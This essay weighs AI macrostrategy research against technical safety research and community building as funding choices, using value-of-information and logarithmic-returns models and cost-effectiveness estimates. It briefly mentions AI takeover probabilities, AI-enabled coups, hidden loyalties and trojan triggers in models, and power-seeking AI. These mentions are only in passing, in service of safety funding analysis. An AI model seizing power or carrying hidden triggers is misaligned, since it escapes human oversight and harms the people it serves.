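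Experts still disagree, at least about what will happen. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts on the course of AI up to 2035 and reported that they "disagreed on almost everything". More than 80% did agree that AI governance would be fragmented, though, and only 5% expected national institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with the technology.

### Reservations about one institute

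Before Muehlhauser discussed the field as a whole, Open Philanthropy had published its doubts about one grantee, the Future of Humanity Institute, when awarding it a grant in 2017. Besides its worries about Bostrom and the junior researchers, Open Philanthropy thought the institute had limited experience of policy analysis and advocacy. It also considered the staff's technical knowledge of machine learning and biotechnology somewhat limited, which might make specialists take their work less seriously or cause the researchers to miss something important.

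Open Philanthropy's reservations were about management and skills, which a funder could do something about. It expected the institute's recent and planned hires to help with the technical gaps. Nothing in its list suggests that it thought strategic research was a bad use of money. It made the grant partly because it knew of no other group with a comparable focus and record on strategic questions about AI.

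### Other reasons, and the replies to them

Some of the other reasons suggested for caution come from critics or researchers rather than funders. Even a funder that shares these worries may not have acted on them.

| Reason for caution | Who has raised it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can check the results soon | 80,000 Hours; Muehlhauser doubted that anyone can forecast far ahead |
| Outsiders can't easily judge the quality | A commenter on Forethought's research |
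| Few people do it well | Muehlhauser, about AI governance generally; 80,000 Hours |
| Nobody may act on the conclusions | 80,000 Hours; Forethought, about its own work |
| Published ideas may do harm | Muehlhauser, about a minority of projects |
| Funders and researchers know each other | Critics of how AI safety funders make grants |

#### Checking the results and judging the work

As 80,000 Hours points out, macrostrategy researchers often theorise about AI systems and political situations that don't exist yet, so they can't easily tell whether they are right. Funders can't easily tell either. If a funder pays for a warning about AI-enabled coups and no coup happens, it is hard to know whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent a coup.

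80,000 Hours replies that the research has already been useful. Partly because of it, people now work on a wider range of dangers than misaligned AI, including engineered pandemics and the gradual loss of human influence. Since nobody knows which dangers will turn out to be real, it seems wise to prepare for several. This is a reasonable argument for some macrostrategy research, but a funder can't use it to decide when to stop. Every new danger on the list takes people and money away from the others, and at some point another won't be worth adding.

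Another reply is that advocacy is hard to evaluate too. If a government passes an AI law and no catastrophe follows, nobody can easily tell whether the law prevented one. So slow feedback is a reason to be careful with many kinds of AI grants. It counts against macrostrategy in particular only where the alternative gives clearer results.

In the meantime, funders have to judge the work itself. In a comment on Forethought's appeal, Serhat, who criticised Forethought's estimate of r, raised a similar objection to its paper on coups. The paper identifies plausible threats, but Serhat asked what evidence shows their relative likelihood and how anyone could test whether the proposed safeguards reduce those threats. A funder can find no fault in any step of such an argument and still not know whether it leaves out something important. The critic of surveys went further, saying that full-time strategy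 researchers don't usually produce more value than people who write posts in their spare time, only more professional-looking documents.

Forethought's staff share some of these worries. They list missing crucial considerations and framing a question wrongly among their most likely causes of failure, and say they seek outside feedback to reduce the risk. A funder can also arrange its own feedback. It might pay a former official to look for unrealistic assumptions in a draft about governments, or withhold half of a grant until the researchers have answered their critics. Together, these steps would probably catch many of the worst mistakes for a few thousand dollars, though they wouldn't prove that the conclusions are right.

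#### Finding people and reaching decision-makers

Macrostrategy researchers have to notice which questions matter, make progress on messy ones, and keep going with little guidance and no clear signs of success. 80,000 Hours says employers are very selective. If few people can do the work well, extra money may go to weaker researchers or just pay good ones to change jobs. Some of Forethought's supporters work elsewhere. Kokotajlo wrote that he would probably want to work at Forethought if he weren't at the AI Futures Project, and Carlsmith, who called it the best institution in the world for this kind of research, had left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic.

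But experienced researchers are scarce partly because there are so few jobs. People can't easily become good at macrostrategy if almost nobody will employ them while they learn. A funder who waits for more experienced researchers before creating positions may wait a long time. Fellowships let funders try people out first, though this works only if somebody capable has time to supervise them.

Even excellent research may have no effect. Macrostrategy is often several steps away from a policy. Its researchers tend to have less contact with officials than governance specialists do, and less say over AI systems than safety researchers inside companies. Forethought says another likely cause of failure is that nobody acts on its good ideas, as is being too slow if very capable AI arrives extremely soon. It employs staff to find people who will carry its ideas forward.

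80,000 Hours replies that researchers don't have to persuade a minister, because grantmakers, founders and people who run training programmes can also act on an idea, and their choices affect what reaches governments later. Forethought, for example, says its research led to the creation of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. An investor can act on a general argument that certain tools would be useful, whereas a legislator usually needs a draft law. But the fund's existence doesn't show that its companies will make anyone safer.

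#### Ideas that might do harm

An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A detailed account of how a small group could use AI to seize power shows companies what to guard against, but it might also help someone plan it. According to Muehlhauser, information hazards were only occasionally the reason strategic research was hard to hand over to outsiders.

The precautions can be modest, as they were for the survey on intermediate goals. Readers first had to request access to the results. One of the survey's authors approved every request, generally within a day, and later let anyone with the link see them. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement, the author explained that the access rule changed partly because the balance of risks and benefits now looked different, and partly because the folder had reached its maximum number of individual readers. Since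 nobody had been turned away, the restriction probably did more to make readers notice the sharing policy than to keep the results secret.

Tighter secrecy leaves fewer people able to find mistakes in a field whose conclusions are already hard to check. For most topics, researchers could show a draft privately to a few critics, remove details that would mainly help an attacker, and publish the rest. A funder can ask for such a plan before it pays. The plan is less effective against harm from a mistaken recommendation, such as a policy that turns out to speed up a race. Wider criticism is usually the better protection against that kind of harm.

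#### Friends funding friends

When everyone in a field knows each other, funders may mistake familiarity for quality, and well-connected researchers may go unchallenged. The former head of a lobbying group that several funders had turned down suggested that friendly relations with researchers could subtly bias grantmakers towards funding research. He recommended written criteria, each worth a set number of points, so that grantmakers would have to explain any decision that went against the scores.

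Written criteria would help rejected applicants see what had gone wrong, but they work best when grantmakers can score something countable. A homelessness charity can score a shelter on how many people it houses, whereas counting a macrostrategy team's papers or citations would reward the team for publishing often. Criteria such as "states what evidence would change the conclusion" seem more promising, though grantmakers would still have to judge whether that evidence was the right kind.

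In such a small field, the people best able to evaluate an argument often know its author. Funders can reduce this conflict of interest by declaring such ties and adding at least one outside reviewer, but they can't remove it without losing most of the expertise.

### Do funders favour research too much?

Some critics think funders haven't been cautious enough about research. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series by the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio should be reversed. The series accepts that a new field needs some abstract research, but argues that this one has largely done it and that good proposals now go unused because nobody turns them into bills and fights for them.

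He blamed this partly on who makes the grants, counting four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on the funders' teams, though this is his inference about their motives. Open Philanthropy gave different reasons when it rejected his group's application. It doubted the group's political skills, and said that money was especially scarce for organisations that lobby, partly because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment. Both accounts could be true, since people with research backgrounds may be poor judges of political skill, but the rejection letter doesn't show that Open Philanthropy thought research was better.

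*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes a newer version of the charge, citing an estimate of 3.6 researchers per advocate. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The evidence includes ratings of AI companies' safety practices, in which the best company scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%, a gain of 24 points that requires no new ideas. The United States also still hasn't made the screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory, although the proposal is old and fairly cheap and could make it harder to produce a dangerous virus.

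Policymakers may also not have heard the case. According to the same essay, only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned "takeover". In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. The essay argues that policymakers need to hear a message repeatedly from independent people, while funders tend to treat the repetition as waste.

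The essay suggests that research is safer to fund than advocacy, because a useless paper may only waste effort, while a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan cause or lock in bad rules. Its author answers that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. That weakens the objection, but an advocate could still make the policy more partisan and the rules worse.

The critics seem largely right about synthetic DNA and safety audits, where there is broad agreement on what to do and another paper explaining why would probably add little. Their case is weaker where it isn't clear which policy to advocate. The essay itself supports its argument with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is and 7% if governments agree to a slowdown and enforce it, though he now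 expects a smaller reduction. Anyone who campaigns for a slowdown on this basis relies on the kind of judgment that macrostrategy researchers make.

The ratios also include everyone who does research on AI governance, not just macrostrategy researchers. The field could have too many papers on how to word an audit requirement and still have too few people studying whether to slow AI down. The CeSIA essay grants that research is how the field finds dangers nobody has thought of, and that it is the right response to truly open questions, such as whether AI systems can be conscious.

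### Grantmakers who saw it differently

Grantmakers have also disagreed about whether macrostrategy would help them in their own work. In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to strengthen the effective altruism movement, considered an application from a group that wanted to improve how important institutions make decisions. The manager assessing it was very uncertain whether such improvements would be good or bad, for instance if the US Department of Defense became better at forecasting progress in AI. The manager wrote that answering such questions would require extensive familiarity with fields such as macrostrategy, and that another crucial consideration could overturn the answer.

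Someone asked whether a lack of macrostrategy research was limiting the fund's grantmaking. The manager thought that knowing more macrostrategy would have helped only a little with this grant, and that first-hand experience of the institutions and seeing more of the applicants' work would have helped much more. The manager thought the answer would have been different if the group had asked for money to lobby for a particular policy. The manager also expected the group's later success to depend on how much relevant research, including macrostrategy, it could draw on.

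More broadly, the manager thought that "free-floating" macrostrategy research wasn't very useful for concrete decisions, but that neither was practical work by people who ignored the larger uncertainties. The manager saw the best hope in finding people who excelled at practical work and could also take account of the larger questions, but called such people extremely rare. The manager also described this whole view as slightly exaggerated.

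The questioner pointed out that the manager's own reasoning used ideas such as crucial considerations and cluelessness, which researchers in the field had developed or spread. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the fund needed more such ideas, because a grantmaker can use a few concepts often and still gain very little from the next paper.

Neel Nanda took a more favourable view. He invited Forethought to apply for funding and supported it with part of his regranting budget. In his comment on Forethought's appeal, he described its task as high-level strategic thinking about what people are missing and what they should prioritise. He thought the track record of such work was "fantastic". He wasn't confident that there was still a lot left to achieve, but thought it plausible enough to deserve a substantial investment.

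Some of his reasons for giving had little to do with macrostrategy. He hadn't found a better use for the money, and he expected Anthropic's employees to start giving, which made him less inclined to wait for one. He also didn't insist on funding only projects that would fail without him. A funder with the same opinion of the research but a stricter rule on this might have refused.

Funders sometimes decline to make a grant for reasons other than doubt. Nanda reported that Open Philanthropy endorsed Forethought but couldn't fund it directly. Lack of staff time can also look like caution. A former grantmaker at the same funder estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating AI safety grants, and had regularly seen proposals that seemed good enough to fund rejected or delayed too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. This shortage may most affect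 unusual proposals that take a long time to judge, as many in macrostrategy do.

The large funders are now at least open to the field. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving accepts expressions of interest from people who want to do macrostrategy research. These don't commit it to funding anyone, but they let people without contacts there propose ideas. Longview's grantmakers study ways to make the future better, and an officer in its AI programme has publicly praised Forethought for asking how to reach good outcomes beyond human survival.

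## How can it be compared with technical research and community building?

A funder considering macrostrategy research has to weigh it against the main alternatives, technical safety research and community building. All three aim to make the arrival of advanced AI go better, so a funder can compare them without first deciding what the long-term future is worth. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared different kinds of safety work this way. He estimated only how many times more valuable one kind was than another, because the unknown value of avoiding a catastrophe is the same for both.

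### The next grant, not the whole field

A funder deciding where to give the next $1 million needs to know the marginal value of each activity, which can be low even in a field whose total value is enormous. Technical safety research as a whole may have done far more good than macrostrategy research, but earlier funders have already paid for many of the best technical projects.

An average return per dollar can be a misleading guide to what more funding would achieve. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, estimated that a $5,200 social event at a large machine learning conference produced about 75 times as much useful research per dollar as a prize competition. Even if that was right, a funder could not expect the same return from spending $1 million on such events, because only so many researchers attend the conference.

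In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt gives another reason to distrust averages: they would be the right figure only if work left undone now could never be done later. In practice, a research grant mostly makes work happen sooner, which Ord calls an advancement.

The three activities also make one another more valuable. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 researchers each produce 0.68 units of good a year. Recruiting ten more through community building adds 6.8 units. If macrostrategy research helps everyone choose better projects, so that each researcher produces 0.76, the same ten recruits add 7.6. The better choice of projects adds 8 units with 100 researchers and 8.8 with 110. Technical work helps macrostrategy too. For example, whether anyone can reliably detect a hidden loyalty in an AI system affects which safeguards against coups are worth proposing.

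*When causes multiply*, an essay on the EA Forum, works out how to divide money between activities like these. It uses output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. If 1% more labour raises output by 1%, and 1% more capital raises it by 0.1%, labour should get ten times as much money as capital.

A commenter replied that such effects are usually small between whole causes. Cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be an immense achievement, yet it might raise the value of saving a life today by only a fraction of a percent. The commenter thought diminishing returns mattered much more, except where a small community controls most of the inputs, and the essay's author agreed. Macrostrategy is probably one of these exceptions, because it has only dozens of dedicated researchers and one large grant could greatly change the size of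 the field.

### What better aim is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision rather than deciding without it.

A funder has 100 units of money for direct work, such as technical research or policy. Each unit does 1 unit of good if the work is well aimed and 0.2 if it isn't. The funder has a 0.6 chance of aiming well, so the expected total is

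100 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 68

Macrostrategy research costing 5 units would raise the chance of aiming well to 0.7, provided the funder acts on it. The remaining 95 units of direct work would then be worth 0.76 each on average, for a total of 72.2. If the funder ignores the research, those units would be worth only 0.68 each, for a total of 64.6. Without the research, the total would be 68, so funding it risks a loss of 3.4 for a possible gain of 4.2. The research is worth funding only if the chance that the funder acts on it is above 3.4 ÷ 7.6, or about 45%.

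The cost of the research doesn't depend on how much money it steers, so the threshold falls as the budget grows.

| Budget | Total without research | Total if research is acted on | Total if it is ignored | Chance of action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 34.2 | 30.6 | 94% |
| 100 | 68 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 45% |
| 200 | 136 | 148.2 | 132.6 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 680 | 756.2 | 676.6 | 4% |

A funder with 50 units should almost never buy this research alone, but a funder with 1,000 should buy it even when that funder will probably ignore the result. Four funders with 50 units each could split the cost and face the 22% threshold, if all four would act on the answer together. But each would do better if the other three paid, since all four could read the published report. This is a reason for large funders to pay for research that small donors also use.

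Community building can have the same effect as a bigger budget. If it doubles the amount of direct work, there is twice as much to steer, and the threshold again falls from 45% to 22%. However, a larger field may be harder to redirect, because more people have built careers on its present topics. If the chance that anyone acts on the research falls from 50% to 20% as the field doubles, research that was worth funding before is no longer worth funding.

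Community building also competes for the same 5 units. Suppose spending them on recruitment would bring in 8 units of extra direct work. The total without any research would then be 103 × 0.68, or about 70. To beat this, the research would need a 72% chance of being acted on, rather than 45%. With a budget of 200, it would need about 35%.

#### What the example leaves out

The answer depends heavily on how much the research improves the funder's aim. If it raises the chance of aiming well only to 0.65, the threshold is 89%. The research could also be wrong. If it misleads the funder one time in five, and lowers the chance to 0.5 in those cases, the threshold is about 75%. A funder who is good at acting on research will also act more effectively on its mistakes.

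Other changes favour research. If badly aimed work does harm, with each unit worth −0.2 instead of 0.2, the threshold falls to 23%. Uncertainty about whether work helps or harms can therefore make research more valuable, even while it makes funders reluctant to give. If an answer also improves a second round of grants of the same size, the threshold also falls, to about 22%.

The example also assumes that nobody learns from doing direct work. In practice, a failed technical project or an unpopular bill can show a funder that it was funding the wrong work, sometimes more convincingly than a report can. It is also unrealistic, for a budget of 1,000, to assume that every unit of direct work does the same amount of good.

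### Dividing money when returns diminish

Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns describes how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. In an area with many different problems, total benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of all the resources spent so far. Increasing total spending from $1 million to $2 million therefore produces roughly as much benefit as increasing it from $100 million to $200 million.

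An invented field shows why. It has ten problems that each take 1 unit of resources to solve, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally useful. The first 10 units solve ten problems, the next 100 solve ten more, and the next 1,000 solve the last ten. Cotton-Barratt explains that this pattern requires problems that vary enormously in difficulty, with only a weak link between difficulty and usefulness. It also doesn't hold in fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best.

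Some evidence supports the law. American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate even though spending on drug research has grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt grants that the disappearance of easy discoveries may not fully explain this pattern. He also cites work suggesting that returns in young fields follow a square root instead of a logarithm.

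#### The rule for shares

If returns are logarithmic, the marginal value of an activity is a coefficient divided by the amount already spent on it. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, interprets the coefficient as the size of the benefit multiplied by how easily money brings success closer. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives a formula of the same form by assuming that a problem's importance and tractability stay constant as people work on it.

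The rule for dividing a total budget follows with a little algebra. Let x, y and z be the amounts for the three activities, with coefficients a, b and c. The total value is

a ln x + b ln y + c ln z

If one activity had a higher marginal value than another, moving a unit to it would do more good. At the best division nothing is left to gain by moving money, so

a/x = b/y = c/z

Each activity's share of the total is therefore proportional to its coefficient. The same rule holds when the activities' effects multiply and their elasticities are constant, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

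These shares are for the whole field, and a single funder should usually divide its grants differently. All the figures in the table are invented, and they assume a funder has 20 units to add to the 200 already spent.

| Activity | Coefficient | Already spent | Marginal value | Ideal share of all 220 units | Where the new 20 should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | 60 | 140 | 0.43 | 132 | 0 |
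| Community building | 30 | 50 | 0.60 | 66 | 10 |
| Macrostrategy research | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 22 | 10 |

In this example, technical research should get most of the field's money, but it already has more than its ideal share, and that money can't be moved. So the new funder splits its money between macrostrategy and community building. A donor with only 5 units should give all of them to macrostrategy.

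The result is very sensitive to the coefficients. If macrostrategy's coefficient is 4 instead of 10, its marginal value drops to 0.40, the lowest of the three, and the whole 20 units should go to community building. Nobody has measured these coefficients, so the rule is better for finding out what two funders disagree about than for setting a budget.

The best split also depends on the shape of the returns curve. If all three activities had square-root returns, the best shares would be proportional to the squares of the coefficients. Coefficients of 60, 30 and 10 would then give macrostrategy only about 2% of the total, instead of the 10% it would get under logarithmic returns. But if only macrostrategy is young enough to have square-root returns, doubling its spending would reduce its marginal value by 29%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

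#### Putting a number on a coefficient

Cotton-Barratt gives a quick formula for estimating the benefit per dollar of research on a single problem. It divides the annual benefit of a solution by current annual spending, multiplies the result by the chance that the problem is solved by the time total spending has grown by some factor, and divides by the natural logarithm of that factor.

His example is nuclear fusion. He assumes that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that annual spending is $5 billion, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the benefit is 200 × 0.5 ÷ 4.6, or about $22 per dollar.

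If reaching a 50% chance took 10,000 times the spending so far, the answer would only halve, to $11. A funder can be very wrong about how hard a problem is without changing the result much, as long as the problem is solvable. If it isn't, the chance of success is close to zero and so is the value of the research. Someone who accepts the cluelessness objection, that no amount of study can reveal whether an action improves the far future, should put that chance near zero for much of macrostrategy, however important the questions are.

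### The case for each activity

The best argument for technical research is that researchers can test its results, for instance by counting how often auditors find a flaw planted in an AI model. A funder can then stop paying for methods that fail. Even 80,000 Hours, which wants more people in macrostrategy, suggests that newcomers try technical safety or governance research first, because the topics are more concrete and the feedback is better.

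But a test of a method doesn't show that the method addresses the right problem or that an AI company will use it. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, an essay that appeared by early 2023, criticized many alignment researchers for having no account of how their work would reach the people building advanced AI. It predicted that success would depend heavily on what the leading developer did in roughly the two years before such a system existed. If so, an excellent technical result could go unused because it didn't fit the final system or reached the wrong company.

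Funders of technical research also have to make strategic judgments, even when they choose testable projects. In its 2023 models, the Center for AI Safety counted one year of research on "trojans", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as worth ten years of research on protecting models from inputs designed to fool them. It gave some other AI research no safety value. The Center had to judge which dangers matter before it could add up the benefits.

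Community building can multiply later work. A grant to a researcher buys that person's time for a year, while a course that brings someone into the field may lead to decades of research, and the newcomer may recruit others. Cotton-Barratt found that this kind of growth can change which work is more valuable. He used estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at a later arrival. When he counted only direct effects, extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable. When he assumed instead that extra work today permanently enlarges a field by the same percentage, work on the later case was about 1.5 times as valuable.

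However, community building is only as valuable as the work it expands, and a field can grow around a mistake, as the one concerned with famine did. Some newcomers would have joined without the programme, and others leave. Most also need years of training, so the case for community building depends on how soon their work will be needed.

Macrostrategy research can change which technical research and community building projects people pursue. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* argues that this matters because the best AI interventions are likely to be more than 100 times as effective as the median one. It estimates that fewer than 20 people were mainly trying to combine forecasts into an overall plan, compared with hundreds working on alignment. It gives more than 70% confidence that an extra person should do macrostrategy rather than other alignment work.

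An invented example shows how much this could matter. A funder chooses one of 100 projects, of which one is worth 100 units and the others are worth 1 each. A random choice is worth about 2 units on average. If research raises the chance of choosing the best project from 1% to 5%, the average rises to about 6.

This helps only if researchers can identify the best project in advance, and the essay gives no data on whether they can or on how unequal the projects are. The essay's inputs also changed. In the comments, the author first guessed that AI would take a year or two to go from unremarkable to controlling the world, and later revised this to a median of about three and a half years, with a range from six months to 15 years. A plan based on the first guess might have needed rewriting.

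The inequality also weakens the logarithmic rule, which assumes that no single discovery dwarfs the rest, because a crucial consideration is a discovery that does. Macrostrategy may produce little for several years and then one argument that changes which problems everybody works on, so neither a smooth curve nor the field's recent output is a very good guide to the value of the next grant.

### What the estimates show

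The Center for AI Safety's models are among the most detailed attempts to measure community building and technical research in the same unit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as protecting models from deceptive inputs.

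In the introductory example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works for 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. That comes to 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million.

The full model then adjusts for the likelihood of reaching each stage of a career, ability, choice of topic, productivity and the chance of leaving AI. It counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. It also counts a year of research as 20% less valuable for each year it lies in the future. These were the results:

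| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a talented scientist directly for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a doctoral student directly for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course on machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
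| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Community-building programmes differ from one another much more than the better ones differ from direct funding, so whether community building beats technical research in general may be the wrong question for a funder to ask. The modellers left out the Atlas Fellowship's aims other than technical safety and hadn't discussed its figures with the main organisers.

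They also warned that most of their assumptions were quick guesses, later adjusted for consistency. These guesses greatly affect the results. Before the adjustments for productivity, leaving the field and delay, the stipends came out at 18,000 research years per $1 million, about 50 times the final figure. With a 20% annual discount, research done eight years from now counts for 17% of its full value. At 10% it would count for 43%, and at 30% for 6%. Changing the discount rate mostly doesn't change how the student programmes rank, except that the student group comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

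Comparisons with direct funding also depend on the assumption that the funder can find a scientist ten times as able as the average. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* couldn't find that figure in the published code. If the scientist were average, direct funding would produce about 17 research years per $1 million, which even the summer course would roughly match.

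None of these figures can rank macrostrategy, because the model counts only technical research. It does show how much a strategic judgment might be worth. In a companion model of programmes for professionals, the Center compared a $65,000 prize for detecting trojans with a hypothetical $50,000 prize for making AI systems averse to seeking power. It assumed that the second topic was ten times as relevant, and the estimate rose from 390 to 9,900 research years per $1 million. Most of that gain came from choosing a different topic. Because the tenfold difference was an assumption, the comparison estimates the value of choosing topics well but provides no evidence that anyone can do so.

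#### Fellowships and their alumni

More recent evidence comes from tracking programme alumni. Open Philanthropy first supported the organisation that became MATS with $250,000 in 2019, when it was a students' side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security.

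That record is impressive, but the 80% includes people who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni now work in the field. If 60 of them would have done so without the programme, it added 20 people, and if only 20 would have, it added 60. A programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants probably admits many who had other good options. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate. Funders also tend to cite MATS because it succeeded, and a fair account of community building would include the side projects that stayed small.

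Fellowships can also support macrostrategy. MATS, for example, has offered mentoring by Forethought's researchers. A grant for fellowships like these is partly community building and partly macrostrategy, so a funder with separate budgets for the two may have trouble deciding which to use.

#### Asking people in the field

Another approach is to ask experienced people how they would divide the money. Their answers could correct a funder's eccentric view, but they are hard to interpret because a preferred split combines several judgments. Someone who wants 5% for macrostrategy may think it useless, or think it valuable but already well funded. The 2022 Rethink Priorities survey asked how people felt about funding particular goals, so its results don't show how much money respondents would move from one activity to another.

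Asking about each part of the calculation separately is more informative, as Cotton-Barratt did when he compared early and late AI scenarios. Five colleagues estimated how many times more resources the later problem would eventually receive. Their answers were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30. He noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. Estimates from so few people at a single institute can't represent the field, but they show where more study might bring experts closer to agreement.

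### Should a funder spread its money?

80,000 Hours argues for preparing for several dangers at once. By the same reasoning, it favors a portfolio approach in which some people work on macrostrategy, even though many macrostrategy questions probably aren't the most urgent.

Uncertainty alone isn't always a reason to divide a budget. If returns didn't diminish, a funder that wanted to do the most expected good would give everything to the activity with the highest expected value, however uncertain the estimate. Investors spread their money partly to avoid ruin, but a funder that supplies only a small part of the world's effort on a problem has less reason to worry about one failed grant.

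Diminishing returns are a better reason. If returns are logarithmic and a funder thinks macrostrategy's coefficient is equally likely to be 20 or 0, the funder should use the average, 10. A 50% chance that the work is useless therefore halves the coefficient but doesn't remove the case for funding it.

Moderate errors in the shares also do fairly little harm. If the true coefficients are 60, 30 and 10, doubling macrostrategy's share from 10% to 20% at the expense of technical research does as much harm as losing 4% of the whole budget. Cutting it to 2% and giving the difference to community building does as much harm as losing 9%. On these assumptions, it is worse to neglect a useful activity almost completely than to overfund it somewhat. But the logarithmic law is least reliable when spending is very small, so this comparison shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts that the activity works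 at all.

Rethink Priorities has built tools that turn a user's assumptions about different causes into a suggested portfolio. One example assumes that spending $1 billion would reduce existential risk by 0.03 percentage points, and that the future contains a trillion years of healthy life. The expected gain is 300 million healthy years, or 300 for every $1,000. With figures like these, a user who maximises expected value tends to get a portfolio entirely of existential risk work, because the size of the future outweighs any diminishing returns. Technical research, community building and macrostrategy are all meant to improve that same future, so its size doesn't help in choosing between them. A comparison of the three would depend much more on each one's chance of success and how quickly its returns fall.

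Open Philanthropy tried to equalise marginal returns across its global health and wellbeing grants. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes importance, neglectedness and tractability as substitutes for a direct estimate when that would be too difficult or error-prone. Funders would need these substitutes more for macrostrategy than for most areas.

Smaller donors have to consider what other donors fund. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* gives the example of Alice, one of ten people who each invest $1 million in a shared fund. She wants the fund to be 70% stocks and 30% bonds. If the other nine buy only stocks, she should put her whole $1 million into bonds, because the fund will still have less in bonds than she wants. Similarly, a donor who thinks macrostrategy should get 5% of AI safety funding could give their whole budget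 to it if larger funders have left its share well below 5%.

The advice assumes that larger funders won't respond to the donor's grant. They might see that macrostrategy now has enough money and give less, in which case the donor has in effect paid for whatever they fund instead. Or the grant might produce work good enough to attract them. Cotton-Barratt left both possibilities out of his basic model. He thought extra money was unlikely to change what others gave in the very short term but might displace some of it eventually. A donor can sometimes find out by asking the larger funder what it would do if the grant went ahead.

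## Does the best mix change as advanced AI comes closer?

The number of years left before transformative AI matters to a donor as much as how a larger funder would respond to a grant, because a doctoral scholarship and a test of today's AI systems produce results at very different times. The donor can ask the funder, but nobody can say how many years are left. In 2014 Ord worked through the effects of timing in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a small policy research group in Oxford.

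### What to do early and what to leave

Ord's reason for leaving work until later was what he called nearsightedness: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. People would waste less of their work by doing it later. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer might discover that another danger mattered more, that laws would have achieved more than technical work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

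Ord also gave four reasons for doing some things early:

- Course setting means finding out that a movement is heading the wrong way and turning it round. The sooner this happens, the less work goes to waste. Most macrostrategy research belongs here.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. An early gain leaves more years in which to use it.
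- Growth means using labour to get more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster, since recruits bring in others, and Ord thought an early hour of it could well produce a hundred later ones. This lasts only until the movement has reached most of the people who are easily interested.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

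He combined these with a Future of Humanity Institute survey, in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. That put most of the risk about 25 to 35 years away. He thought that over such a period, specific research done immediately could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or a better direction could be worth ten times as much. If he was measuring both against the same hour of later work, growth was at least a hundred times as valuable as specific research. He offered these as plausible magnitudes and didn't calculate them.

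Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth for about ten years, and that research on particular dangers should take over in later decades. He made exceptions for early research that can show whether a danger is real, make the subject respectable to academics, or keep supporters from losing interest in something very abstract. He valued such research for its effects on course setting and growth.

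Nearsightedness turned out to be a real problem. In 2014, for example, nobody could test a large language model because none existed. It is less clear whether the community followed the rest of the advice. When a forum editor recirculated the essay in 2026 and asked readers whether the past decade's priorities had been right, one complained that talent and money had repeatedly moved away from projects that were making the community grow.

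### How long is left

The three forecasts below give different dates for advanced AI and define it differently. All come from Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What the AI can do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Toby Ord | Take over the world if it were misaligned, while doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
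| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Do all the work that people now do remotely | 2045 |

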